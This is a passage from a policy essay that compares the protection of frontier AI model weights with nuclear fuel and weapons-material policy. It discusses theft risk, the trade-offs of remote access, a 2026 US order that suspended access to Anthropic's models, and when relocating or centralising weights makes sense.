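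The closest nuclear counterpart to a set of weights may be a bomb design, since both are information that a thief can take without anyone noticing. A design is useless without the uranium. The Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) observes that a stolen frontier model needs data-center-scale hardware. A small criminal group would therefore struggle to run one. But foreign states are among the most likely thieves and many have the hardware, and open models that need less hardware keep improving. The uranium programs mainly defended against terrorists, but for weights the most worrying thief is a foreign intelligence service, which is also best able to get into a well-guarded site.

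Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI still teaches us something. That is a fair reason to compare the two, but not to copy the policy. One of the cautionary cases she reports is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. A plan to keep all frontier weights in American data centers would invite the same complaint.

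### Remote access in place of LEU fuel

Remote access is meant to do for a model's users what LEU fuel did for reactor operators, but it leaves them with less.

| | Operator with LEU fuel | User with remote access |
|---|---|---|
| What the user has on site | the fuel | only the model's answers |
| If the supplier stops | the reactor runs until the fuel is used up | the service ends at once |
| Who can see the work | the operator and its inspectors | the provider too |
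| Freedom to change things | within the reactor's license | only what the provider allows |

The supply risk became obvious in June 2026. On June 12 the US Commerce Department sent a letter telling the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski report that international access to Fable returned on July 1, with tighter safeguards.

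The US government's order to suspend access gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic believed the government was reacting to a way of getting around Fable's safeguards. It said the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, though it had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access, while some early American testers, such as Cisco, kept theirs.

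Export rules had not generally treated a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export. The June order changed that, so a developer that keeps its weights in the United States can no longer freely sell access abroad. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Washington's choice of which allies could use the best models for cyber work was still causing friction around NATO's July summit, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a plan published in July, the European Commission acknowledged that opaque processes often determine whether frontier AI is available, according to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026).

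A reactor operator whose supplier refused to sell more LEU would have had months or years to find another, because it already had fuel in its core, whereas businesses that had built Fable into their work had no notice.

Users with remote access can do most everyday tasks with the model without buying hardware or training anything. Poorer countries may gain on balance, because most of them never had the weights of a closed frontier model to lose. They are worse off only compared with what they could do if the weights were published.

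Privacy is one such loss. With published weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers and keep its patients' data there, a benefit that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) emphasizes. Remote users send their data to the provider, and the monitoring that makes remote access safer also makes it less private. Anthropic, for example, required 30 days' retention of customer data with Fable so that it could investigate attempts to defeat its safeguards.

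People who lose access to a model's weights also lose control over the model. Someone with the weights can adapt the model to a language that the developer neglected, examine how it works and keep using it after the developer retires it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that published weights spread the ability to develop and govern AI beyond a few powerful countries and laboratories. Without the weights, smaller developers lose some independence because they have to build their products on a competitor's service.

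Woodward and Rogoyski recommend measures that might compensate dependent states: negotiating guarantees of access, running models on their own computers, using open-weight models as a hedge and pooling resources with neighbors. Guarantees are probably the least reliable. The United States promised its allies the use of GPS, but Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could still turn GPS off.

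A stronger remedy is to let users hold the weights of models that no longer need protection. If open models trail by about four months, a provider could install last year's model on a government's own machines, and thieves who stole it would gain little beyond what they could already download. The government could then fall back on that model if the newest one became unavailable. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes a similar division, with open weights for less dangerous systems and controlled access for the most capable. The fallback would be weakest in areas such as cyber defense, where open models trail by more.

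The IAEA keeps a reserve of LEU at Ulba to supply countries that lose their usual source of fuel. A neutral body could also keep a copy of a current model and serve it to users whose access had been cut off. But the fuel reserve creates little danger because LEU is unusable in a weapon, while a reserve copy of a frontier model would give thieves one more place to steal it from.

### Putting everything in one store

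Suppose a developer keeps five different models at separate sites, each with a 2 percent chance of theft a year. Moving all five to one site with a 1 percent chance cuts the expected number of stolen models from 0.10 to 0.05 a year. It also raises the chance of losing all five in the same year from about 3 in a billion to 1 in 100.

A single developer usually benefits from keeping its models in one store, because thieves mostly want the newest model and taking four older ones with it does little extra harm. The case for this is weaker when several developers share the store, since one corrupt employee could expose the best work of all of them and one failure could interrupt everyone's service. Belfield suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together at facilities with extensive security. Such a project would have more money for guards than any one company,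 but it would also attract the most capable spies.

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, is a better precedent for a central store of information than the 2012 intrusion at Y-12. Los Alamos was a closed town under military guard, but Soviet agents still obtained its secrets. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, expects that key AI ideas would leak from a similar project at a similar rate. The weights would be easier to protect.

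Staffing would limit what a central store could do. Background checks can take months or years, and by some measures almost half of the best AI researchers are originally from China. Nevo considers this manageable because the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups that work directly on frontier models.

### Where relocation looks strongest and weakest

The best candidate for removal is a model that its developer has just trained and not yet released. Only some of the developer's staff use it, its lead over open models is at its largest, and no customer has received outputs that could be used to imitate it. Removing it from a rented or foreign data center makes sense if the developer has controlled copying there from the start and already has a better-guarded site with enough chips. Leftover training copies of the newest model are nearly as good candidates, and the developer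 can delete them instead of moving them.

The case for clearing sites is weaker for a model that millions of people use. Its developer needs many copies to serve them, so it can clear the few worst sites but not all of them. If a weak site serves many customers, upgrading its security may be wiser than clearing it, particularly when other models are only a few months from matching the one stored there. Relocation is also harder to justify for a system that a foreign government needs for its own defense, unless that government gets a local model to fall back on.

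Relocation achieves almost nothing if the developer has poor records of its copies, because the developer cannot know whether it has removed every copy from a site. Relocation also makes no sense for models like Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.
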